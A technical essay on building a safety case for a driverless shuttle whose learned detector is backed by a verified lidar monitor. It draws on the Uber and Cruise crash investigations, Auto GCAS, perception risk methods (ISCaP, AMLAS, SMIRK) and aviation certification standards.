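A monitor with its own lidar would have had little advantage over one that read the detector's reported positions, since the detector had located the woman. Either monitor could have reacted earlier by tracking her sideways movement without classifying her, because a change of class could not then have erased the track. Guajardo and colleagues include velocities in their certificate for moving objects, and a similar check might have detected several seconds earlier that she was walking towards the lane. But a car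 that brakes for everyone who moves towards its lane would stop often on a busy street.

Perception Simplex might not have intervened, because it relies on the planner to handle any obstacle the detector reports, and the detector reported the woman throughout. To cover this crash, its designers would have to count a reported obstacle as missing when the software wrongly predicts that the obstacle will stay out of the vehicle's path.

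The car already had a separate safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system's command took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 s before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to walk past. In the other three, it would have reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, but the results agree with the calculation above that even braking this late could have saved her.

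After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed on priorities with Volvo and kept the Volvo system on. It also removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit (how fast deceleration can increase) to 20 m/s³, and kept each object's track when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

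### Four fatal crashes

The Tempe crash is one of four fatal crashes in the survey by Bansal and colleagues. In the other three, the automation failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a barrier that absorbs the energy of an impact), respectively. The survey includes driver assistance systems, which rely on an attentive driver. Bansal and colleagues left out other fatal crashes because no public investigation reports were available, but thought these seemed to follow the same pattern.

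The four cases show that automated vehicles have failed to react to large obstacles and that people have died as a result. They are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. If they were a random sample of fatal crashes, the 95% lower bound on the share involving an undetected or ignored obstacle would be 47%. The bound for undetected obstacles alone would be about 25%, because the detector in Tempe did report the woman. However, the sample is not random, because investigators choose which crashes to examine and publish reports on. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of obstacles that the same vehicles detected.

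Bansal and colleagues add that their descriptions of how the automation responded do not necessarily identify the cause of each crash. The list is a good reason to build a monitor for missed obstacles, but it can't be used to estimate how many deaths the monitor would prevent.

### Harm from needless braking

Uber delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and official investigations give some idea of the harm false alarms can do. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating reports that Tesla Model 3 cars slowed sharply for no reason while adaptive cruise control was on. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, none involving a crash or injury, and closed the case without any action by the manufacturer.

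In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating hard braking by the robotaxis of Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. It examined 7,632 reports of hard braking and found ten crashes with four injuries. According to Smart Cities Dive, each of the four crashes with injuries involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. In August 2024 Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis and reduced the unexpected braking with a software update. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reports that the update improved perception, prediction and planning.

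The Cruise figures amount to one crash per 763 reports. If each injury counts as 1,000,000 units of harm, the average hard-braking event at Cruise caused about 520 units. The shuttle calculation gave the same value to a dangerous failure, and its limit for a false stop was about 20,000. By this measure, needless braking in a city does harm, but much less than would justify doing without a monitor. The estimate is rough, because the braking was probably justified in some of the events and the calculation assumed one false stop per 100 hours. It also doesn't cover motorways.

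One fault can cause both needless braking and missed obstacles. A 2024 recall notice, reproduced in Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2023*, concerns a radar that Ford had misaligned in production. Adaptive cruise control could treat an overhead object as an obstacle and slow or stop the car. Automatic emergency braking used the same radar and could lose some or all of its function. In Littlewood and Rushby's risk formulas, a fault like this adds to both M1 and M2, the terms for shared mechanisms, and formally verifying the emergency braking software would not reduce either term.

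### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and its fallback manoeuvre then increased the harm. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane struck a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the robotaxi's path. She entered its lane about 6.6 m ahead, 0.78 s before the robotaxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the software commanded braking only 0.25 s before impact, and the robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h.

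The software had largely lost track of her as a pedestrian by then. It braked because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, without identifying what it was. This supports Bansal and colleagues' argument that avoiding a collision does not require recognising the obstacle. A lidar monitor that checked the path every 0.1 s could have triggered braking about 0.4 s sooner, which would at least have made the first impact less severe.

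The robotaxi ran over the woman, stopped, and began to move again 0.05 s later, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying still and pulling over according to the type of collision. It had wrongly classified this one as a side collision, so it pulled over to get out of traffic. The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk.

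The robotaxi's left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, and the vehicle's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The robotaxi stopped because a wheel was slipping, which put the software into a restricted mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 m. The wheel check did not depend on perceiving the surroundings. Like the ModelPlex model monitor, it reacted when the vehicle did not move as expected.

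The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. As on Flight 903, the equipment worked as designed, but the design was wrong for the situation. A proof that the robotaxi always pulls over after a side impact would still have been valid, even though the robotaxi dragged the woman.

The shuttle team would have to show that the fallback is safe from every state in which it can begin, including with a person under the vehicle. After a collision, the monitor could keep the shuttle stopped until it has new evidence that the path is clear. A roof lidar can't detect anything under the vehicle, so the shuttle would have to wait until someone had checked there. While it waits, it can block traffic or emergency services. At Cruise, remote staff connected within 5 s, but the robotaxi was already moving. Cruise updated its software and stated that, with the update, the robotaxi would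 have stayed still in this incident.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is a monitor with a much better record. It has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery. If that path is about to touch the ground, the system warns the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of those pilots was a student who had lost consciousness and, according to Air Combat Command, would have hit the ground in less than four seconds.

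Each save is strong evidence that the system works when needed, especially when the pilot was unconscious. But the totals come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't give a success rate, which would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent. The saves alone therefore can't confirm the laboratory's separate estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes.

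The designers had good reason to worry about needless interventions. Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had already received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

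The Auto GCAS team avoided needless interventions by making the system act very late. Test flights showed that pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 s to hitting the ground. Auto GCAS takes over when only 0.25 to 0.8 s of reaction time remain, by which point almost any pilot would already have pulled up. It can wait this long because the F-16's recovery manoeuvre is powerful and its engineers know how much height the manoeuvre needs. Uber also wanted to avoid needless interventions, but its software waited a second after recognising the emergency and then did not brake hard. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of Auto GCAS flight tests before the system entered service.

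Auto GCAS also has a far easier perception problem than a road vehicle. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain, and satellite and inertial navigation then locate the aircraft on it, so the system never has to recognise a mountain in a camera image. The map could be wrong or the navigation could drift, but engineers can check the map in advance, and terrain doesn't move. A shuttle could use a map to locate walls and kerbs, but it would still have to detect people with its sensors.

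The same programme's system for preventing collisions between aircraft does not rely on a detector either. The F-16s exchange signals during training flights and agree on how to avoid each other, choosing among nine manoeuvres. Pedestrians carry no equipment for exchanging such signals. The good record of Auto GCAS therefore supports the Simplex principle of a simple fallback that takes over at the last safe moment, but it is not evidence that a monitor can find obstacles on an open road.

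### What service records cannot show

Dangerous faults can be too rare to appear in a fleet's record. Cruise estimated that the fault behind the San Francisco dragging could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 to 300 million miles without one to support the claim that the rate is no higher than Cruise's estimate.

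Cruise had driven just over 5 million miles when the crash happened. One such crash in that distance is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between one per 0.9 million miles and one per 200 million. That range is too wide to confirm or refute Cruise's estimate, which came from simulations and a review of past driving.

Human operators can also hide a fault. The NTSB found that Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, a total of about 560,000 miles. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, yet the software had no provision for them. When an attentive operator brakes in time, a dangerous prediction causes no accident, and the fault goes unrecorded unless someone studies what the software would have done.

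Published injury counts for the same system can differ. An investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. In January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, its *ODI Resume* (2025) listed five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, so a team has to check what each one covers before using them to calculate an injury rate.

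The same investigation identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, so about 1 in 220 ended in a collision. This ratio covers only conflicts that Cruise had recorded. If a detector misses a pedestrian who gets out of the way in time, the software and the remote operator may both fail to notice anything unusual. Such near misses would be the most useful evidence about missed obstacles, because they are more common than collisions and nobody gets hurt.

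Each software update also makes the earlier driving record weaker evidence of safety. Uber's new software had not driven the 50,000 trips, and its better result in the simulated crash shows only that it handles that situation. Cruise stopped operating, so the on-road effect of its final update will remain unknown. The monitor's earlier record does not apply after an update either, because the monitor's coverage can change when the detector changes, as it did in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues.

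A lidar monitor can record near misses before it is allowed to control the brakes. It runs in the background, and the team stores the sensor data whenever the monitor reports an obstacle that the detector didn't. Someone then has to review each disagreement, since spray or snow will cause many of them. Obstacles that both the detector and the monitor miss will not be recorded.

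## How the safety case is assembled and which risks remain

The safety case is used to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers on its route. Its top claim is that the shuttle has at most two dangerous failures per million hours on one campus road, by day and in dry weather. The calculation attributes about 1.2 of the two to the detector and its lidar monitor, and brakes that fail after a justified alarm can add 0.2. That leaves 0.6 for everything these figures don't cover.

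### From the top claim to the evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote templates for arguments of this kind. The templates allow five types of step: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, replacing it with an equivalent claim about something else, calculating or proving it, and supporting it directly with evidence. Each step needs a side claim that justifies it. For example, the team may replace "the shuttle stops in time" with "the modelled shuttle stops in time", which it can prove. The side claim is that the real shuttle moves and brakes as the model assumes. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real case must state and justify them.

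In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) also follow a rule, which they credit to John Rushby, that every step inside the argument should be deductive, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Uncertain inferences, such as generalising from test results, belong only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence directly supports a claim. This makes the doubt easier to find, though it doesn't remove any.

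For the shuttle, each of the five claims begins with one kind of evidence and has to rely on another at some point:

| Claim | Main evidence | What other evidence must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor meets its specification | Proof about the code | Tests showing that the processor and sensors behave as the proof assumes |
| The specification implies safety | Proof about a model of motion | Observations of how people and vehicles move |
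| The monitor's inputs are true enough | Geometric proof for obstacles above a certain size | Staged encounters with low, dark and partly hidden obstacles |
| The fallback works | Brake tests | A survey of the route and incident records showing that it is safe to stop there |
| What is left is rare enough | Probability calculation | Measured rates, and a decision by a responsible person |

The last column needs the most attention, because a result can change its meaning when it is used with a different kind of evidence. The proof uses a single deceleration, 4 m/s², but brake tests give a range of values. If 1 stop in 1,000 is weaker than 4 m/s², the proof covers only the other 999, and the team has to include the weak stop in the probability calculation. The team also has to include obstacles too small for the geometric proof. If it omits either one, no part of the safety case accounts for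 that exception.

For the monitor, the Adelard templates use three guards, which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the shuttle, these could be a visibility check, a lidar self-test and the braking rule. The safety case needs a separate side claim to justify combining the guards. That claim would be doubtful here, because fog could cause errors in all three if they use the same lidar.

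### Linking crashes to missed frames

Salay and colleagues point out that safety cases often include both vehicle-level claims about crashes and detector tests that count errors in single frames, without connecting the two. They cite the Adelard templates, which contain a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but do not show how the second figure affects the first.

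Salay and colleagues fill this gap with the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP. It divides crashes caused by perception errors into hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left in front of traffic. For each situation, the crash probability is

P(situation) × P(dangerous pattern of errors in that situation) × P(crash, given both).

The total risk is the sum of the risks from every listed situation, plus a residual term for situations that nobody listed. The team can treat this total as a budget and divide it among the situations.

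Their worked example is a car with a lidar detector that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the argument takes four steps:

1. A physical analysis and simulations show that an interruption of 0.48 s in the braking can cause a crash if it comes at the worst moment. This is about five frames.
2. The software that tracks objects remembers the stopped car for nine missed frames. The detector must therefore miss it in at least 14 frames to cause a crash.
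3. The approach lasts up to 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of at least 14 is the sum of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k) for k from 14 to 55.
4. The researchers estimate p from public driving recordings made in and around Karlsruhe, separately for crowded and uncrowded scenes.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
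| Share of frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on this share (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest share of scenes of this type | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk per approach | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 m and count every dangerous pattern as a crash, which gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this bound allows about one crash every 125 hours from this situation alone. They leave the residual term open.

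Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. The researchers had only 67 crowded frames, so they had to allow a wide margin. With as many crowded frames as uncrowded ones and the same miss rate, the bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value. The team can use ISCaP in this way to decide which data to collect next.

The figure for crowded scenes is also less conservative than it appears, because Salay and colleagues calculate the margin with an approximation that works poorly for three misses in 67 frames. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of about 15% instead of 11%. With that value, the total risk would be about 16 times higher.

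A larger problem is the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose the detector never recognises 1 car in 1,000, perhaps because of its unusual shape. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, far less than the margin of error. But every approach to such a car produces the dangerous pattern, so the risk per approach rises from 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³. Salay and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for unusual cars and suggest a separate formula for them. A team could avoid the problem by counting missed encounters instead of missed frames, but it would need far more recordings.

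Salvi and colleagues reused ISCaP for a camera detector but left out the step from single frames to a whole approach. They inserted their miss rate per frame, 23%, where the template requires the probability of a dangerous pattern of misses. Although this counts a single missed frame as a crash, it made their bound too low, because at a 23% miss rate the formula for 14 misses in 55 frames gives about 40%.

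The published template has no monitor, but a monitor's effect can be included in the last factor, the probability of a crash after a dangerous pattern. Salay and colleagues set this probability to 1. If the shuttle's monitor stops it in 99 of 100 such encounters, the factor becomes 0.01. In the original template, the team only has to recalculate the detector's error rates after retraining. With a monitor, the last factor can change too, because the monitor's coverage can change, as Terrosi and colleagues found when they measured it for successive versions of a learned driver.

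### Turning a vehicle requirement into a detector requirement

ISCaP is used to calculate risk and gives no guidance on developing the detector. A team can get that guidance from AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides AMLAS into six stages: scope of the safety case, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and includes a template for part of the safety argument, which the team completes.

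One example is a detector for stop signs. The team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles it can accept, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It divides this by the number of signs along 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing one sign. It then uses the frame rate, the braking distance and the way the vehicle combines frames to convert that probability into a requirement per frame. In the example, the detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one lies within 80 m on the planned path. Fewer than 1% of frames may contain a false detection, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

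A detector can meet the 95% per-frame requirement even if it misses one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears. The safety case should therefore also include a per-sign requirement.

AMLAS also covers differences between the network the team tested and the one in the vehicle. A small on-board computer may need a lighter software library that stores the network's values less precisely, which can make the network less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware.

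The method still depends on the rest of the safety case, because the first part of its argument assumes that engineers have correctly identified what the vehicle needs from the detector. If they have overlooked a hazard, they can complete all six stages successfully without addressing it.

### SMIRK, a published case that outsiders can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for country roads. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the researchers published its software, data and safety case. The operating conditions are deliberately simple, with a single pedestrian or object in each scene, but the safety case contains all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

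In SMIRK, a radar finds objects on a collision course, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks for unfamiliar input by compressing the image and reconstructing it, which works well for images like those in its training data. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK rejects the object and ignores it in all later frames. The researchers switched this check off for objects closer than 10 m, where its results were highly unreliable.

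SMIRK's check is meant to prevent needless braking. In the hazard analysis, the team judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about sudden braking for a harmless object. The check can therefore remove a reason to brake, as the checker in the railway simulation did.

The team tested the detector on 208,884 images that had played no part in its development:

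| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone had too many false detections. The check solved this problem, but within 80 m it added 2,762 missed pedestrians while removing 307 false detections, or about nine misses for every false detection removed. All the additional misses were within 50 m, where braking is most urgent.

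The test images contained a simulated man, woman and child. In the published counts, the man accounted for 2,546 of the misses added by the check. If the three appeared equally often within 50 m, as they did overall, SMIRK missed the man in more than 8% of his images within that distance, although the average for all three was 3.2%, well within the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues examined the child separately as the most difficult case and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 m. In the earlier internal tests, which used different simulated people, the check had added 20 misses.

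Three simulated human figures are too few to estimate how many real people the check would reject. The false detections are no more realistic, because the simulator had only spheres, cones and similar shapes in place of animals or rubbish bins. One of the main lessons Borg and colleagues draw from the project is that using a simulator particularly limits the value of examples without pedestrians.

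The tests of the complete system use 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance. The selection aims to cover every pair of values at least once, such as a fast car with a child. This is a good way to find faults, but the scenarios are not a random sample and can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. The shuttle team could borrow the method, but because the shuttle has no driver, it should slow down or stop when the check flags an unfamiliar object instead of ignoring the object.

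### The risks that remain

No combination of these methods removes all the risk. The table lists the risks that remain for the shuttle, the evidence that limits each one, and the type of argument that can justify accepting it.

| Residual risk | Evidence that limits it | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and the monitor miss the same obstacle | Geometric size limits and replays of the detector's misses | Numerical bound |
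| The monitor checks the wrong property | Accident reports and outside review | Judgement, then surveillance in service |
| The shuttle leaves its operating conditions unnoticed | Tests of the checks for fog, wet roads and location | Restriction of use |
| The fallback causes harm | Brake tests, a survey of the route and incident records | Restriction of use |
| The monitor raises false alarms | Counts from ordinary driving | Numerical bound and comparison with existing vehicles |
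| Timing or hardware fails | Timing analysis, component failure rates and self-tests | Numerical bound |
| Retraining changes the detector | New tests of the detector and of the monitor's coverage | No release until the tests are complete |
| A hazard is missing from the list | Crash statistics, independent reviews and near misses | Surveillance in service |

Obstacles that both the detector and the monitor miss account for half of the shuttle's budget of one failure per million hours. This figure assumes that the monitor catches 99 of every 100 obstacles the detector misses. If it catches only 97, this risk triples and alone exceeds the whole budget.

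The risk that the property itself is wrong is hard to quantify. The team can check the property against past accidents and ask whether it would have triggered the right action in time. "The path ahead is clear" would have failed this test on the San Francisco collision, because the woman was under the robotaxi and no longer in front of it.

**Leaving the operating conditions.** Restricting the operating conditions reduces risk only if the vehicle detects when it has left them. Suppose the shuttle spends 1% of its time in fog that its visibility check misses, and fails 100 times as often there. The fog then adds about as much risk as all the remaining hours, which doubles the total and exceeds the risk budget. Salvi and colleagues assumed that a separate device would recognise the conditions they had excluded. About 13% of their validation images fell outside the approved conditions, so this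 device would be needed often.

The team can set the restriction on use by testing the detector in increasingly bad conditions. Paterson and colleagues show this for fog, with illustrative figures. They increase the fog's density until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that density with the fog expected on the route. If fog on the route can be denser, the operator has to restrict use or improve the detector.

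The risks from a harmful fallback and from false alarms both depend on where the shuttle stops. To avoid a harmful stop on a level crossing, the team can remove the crossing from the route or forbid the shuttle to enter it unless the far side is clear. For false alarms, the team can count needless stops in ordinary driving and compare the resulting injuries with those caused by existing buses. It should not simply make the monitor less sensitive, because this would increase the first risk in the table.

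**Hardware faults.** A proof about the monitor's code doesn't cover hardware failures, such as a dead lidar. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails without warning once every 10,000 hours. If staff test it every morning before a ten-hour day, a fault lasts five hours on average, so the monitor is out of action for 0.05% of the time. The detector and planner together make two dangerous errors per 10,000 hours, so about 0.1 errors per million hours would occur while the monitor is out of action. Without the morning test, a fault could persist for months. This calculation assumes that no single event causes both the monitor fault and the dangerous error, which would not hold if the systems shared a power supply.

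To guard against timing faults, the team can prove a maximum delay for the monitor's own processor and set the braking threshold to allow for it. An independent clock can trigger the brakes if a check takes longer than that.

Every retrained detector needs new tests of its miss rate and of the monitor's coverage. Retraining remains an open risk unless a written rule makes completing these tests a condition of putting the new version into service.

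The residual term covers hazards nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could be a basis for that term. This is a reasonable starting point, but the list describes accidents with human drivers. A robotaxi that pulls over with a person underneath is a new kind of accident, and we cannot estimate how often such accidents will happen from a percentage of past ones.

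A team can also estimate how many problems its reviewers have missed. Borg and colleagues did this for their documents with capture–recapture, a method used to count wildlife. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, including 10 of the same ones, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. For hazards, the estimate will usually be too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

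Some hazards become visible only in service. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, which emerged when hospitals used the system, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis. For the shuttle, an equivalent process would include a weekly review of near misses, and someone would need the authority to stop the service.

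### Deciding what risk to accept

A numerical target is the simplest test, but someone has to choose the number. At two dangerous failures per million hours, a fleet of 100 shuttles that each drive ten hours a day would have about seven in ten years. The operator, the authority and road users may disagree about whether this is acceptable.

The team could avoid setting an arbitrary safety target by requiring the shuttle to be at least as safe as a bus with a human driver on the same road. This requires a reliable accident rate for the bus, but a single campus route produces too few accidents to provide one. National figures include driving at night, in rain and on faster roads, so using them would make the shuttle look safer than it is.

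British safety law uses a different principle, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Even after meeting a target, the operator must make any further improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second lidar near the bumper would halve the number of obstacles that both detector and monitor miss, preventing about 1.8 dangerous failures across the fleet in ten years. If the operator values preventing each failure at £2 million, the benefit is £3.6 million. The sensors would cost £500,000 at £5,000 per shuttle, so the operator should install them. The principle would probably still require them if they cost £4 million, since that is only slightly more than the benefit.

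All three tests can hide differences in risk between people. In SMIRK, the average was acceptable even though the system missed one person far more often than the others. A shuttle team should therefore report separate miss rates for children, wheelchair users and people lying on the ground, and decide whether each rate is acceptable.

Surveillance in service supports these tests but can't replace them. It can show that a rate is higher than the team claimed, but for rare failures this may take years, and passengers are exposed to the risk in the meantime.

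### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

A common objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team trying to show that its system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and read doubtful results favourably. A long, orderly argument can then make everyone more confident without making the system safer.

SMIRK shows how this could happen even in a careful and open project. Its requirement for sequences of five images allows two or more misses in at most 1% of them, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the second limit but not the first, yet the verification report concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The different limit may be a slip, and readers can find it only because the researchers published their counts. But if the slip had turned a pass into a failure, someone would probably have checked it.

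Bloomfield and colleagues respond by making doubts part of the case. Their templates belong to an approach called Assurance 2.0, which uses the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. For example, one claim might be that the shuttle's monitor catches 99 of 100 obstacles missed by the detector. A recording in which both miss a child's bicycle is evidence against the claim, especially if there are several like it. If all the test obstacles were upright dummies, the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker.

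The team records each doubt next to the claim in the safety case. It can answer the doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt open for the person who accepts the residual risk. For the dummies, it could test objects lying on the road, or limit the claim to obstacles above a certain height and look for another way to protect people who have fallen. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They held two workshops where defence officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates.

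Listing doubts in the safety case addresses bias better than asking engineers to be objective, because a reader can see which doubts the team considered and how it dealt with them. It doesn't remove the bias, since a team can fill the list with doubts it has already answered or dismiss a serious one in a sentence. Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods for reducing personal and organisational bias outside their study, and they describe calculating overall confidence from several doubts as a research topic. In many cases, the result will be a judgement that the remaining doubts are no longer significant.

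Who raises the doubts therefore matters at least as much as the notation. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network carried out SMIRK's verification, and they found the additional misses using separate images. The case still passed because the average stayed below the limit. If a reviewer had recorded the doubt "the check may reject some people far more often than others", the team would have had to look at the man's results before closing the entry.

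## What certification authorities and standards accept

An authority or independent assessor must accept the team's safety case, usually under rules written for conventional software. The decision depends on how much credit they give the verified monitor and on what the team must still show about the detector. A monitor gets credit if using it lets the team develop the detector to a lower grade or support it with weaker evidence. Aviation has the most detailed rules on this, although several are still drafts.

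### How aviation grades software

Aircraft engineers start from the worst thing a failure could cause and give each part a design assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic failures down to E for failures with no effect on safety. On large aircraft, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours, a hazardous one (level B) once in 10⁷ and a major one (level C) once in 10⁵. The level determines how thoroughly a team must specify, review and test the part's software. It isn't a failure rate, and aviation practice assigns no failure probability to software, so the usual calculation doesn't include Littlewood and Rushby's probability that the monitor is imperfect.

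A system's design can lower the assurance level its parts need. ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows this when a failure can occur only if two independent parts both contain errors. If the failure would be catastrophic, developers may build one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. For example, if an unmanned aircraft taxis with a learned detector and hitting a person counts as catastrophic, the team could develop an independent lidar monitor to level A and the detector to level C.

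The detector can have a development assurance level below A only if the monitor can prevent the collision without the detector's help. ARP4754 requires each part to have at least the level that its own errors would justify. If the monitor reads the detector's list of detections, one missed person is enough to cause a collision, so the detector needs level A however well the team has verified the monitor.

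### What a proof is worth under DO-333

The monitor's code falls under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. At level A, tests must exercise every statement and decision in the code, and show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets a team replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The team must justify that the assumptions in its model hold and that its method is sound, meaning it never confirms a false property. The team must still run tests on the actual processor, even if its proof extends to the machine code, as VeriPhy's does.

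DO-333 therefore makes a verified monitor cheaper to certify, but neither it nor the usual coverage tests help certify the detector. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage. A detector tested on one photograph of an empty road could pass a coverage requirement that a braking rule with an untested branch would fail.

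### ASTM F3269 gives the monitor the most credit

ASTM International published F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes a version of the Simplex architecture. As He and Schumann explain, it treats the learned component's output as unassured even if all the component's inputs are reliable. The monitor must be conventional software with its own certification, and the fallback must also be assured, though it may offer only restricted operation.

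In the F3269 architecture, the learned component needs no safety assurance of its own if the monitor recognises every dangerous output in time and the fallback can recover. This condition is easy to meet for an aircraft that must stay within a certain area, because satellite navigation can give the monitor the aircraft's position. But if a detector must find people, the monitor needs its own reliable information about where people are. The team has to find a source for this information, since F3269 supplies only the architecture.

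He and Schumann's runway system goes further than the standard, because its monitor can switch to a second network before using the fallback. They regard the monitor as providing assurance that the second network performs safely, although the network itself remains unassured. That claim seems too strong. The monitor's rule may be correct, but the conditions under which it accepts the second network came from simulation results, so the assurance can be no more reliable than those simulations.

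### EASA requires learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the opposite approach and asks for evidence about the learned component itself. It calls this learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, describe it as an extension of conventional development assurance to data and training. For the shuttle's detector, the team would have to do the following:

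- define what the training and test data must contain, and check that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled;
- test the trained network on independent data that represents its operating conditions;
- give a quantified bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs;
- show that converting the network for the on-board computer doesn't degrade it;
- record how each version came about, from the raw data to the delivered network.

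The bound on generalisation is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Applicants can use the rule of three if the test encounters are independent and representative, or they can use theoretical bounds based on the network's complexity. EASA leaves the choice of method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) identifies this as an open problem for developers. The choice gives teams flexibility, but they may not learn until late in a project whether their method is good enough.

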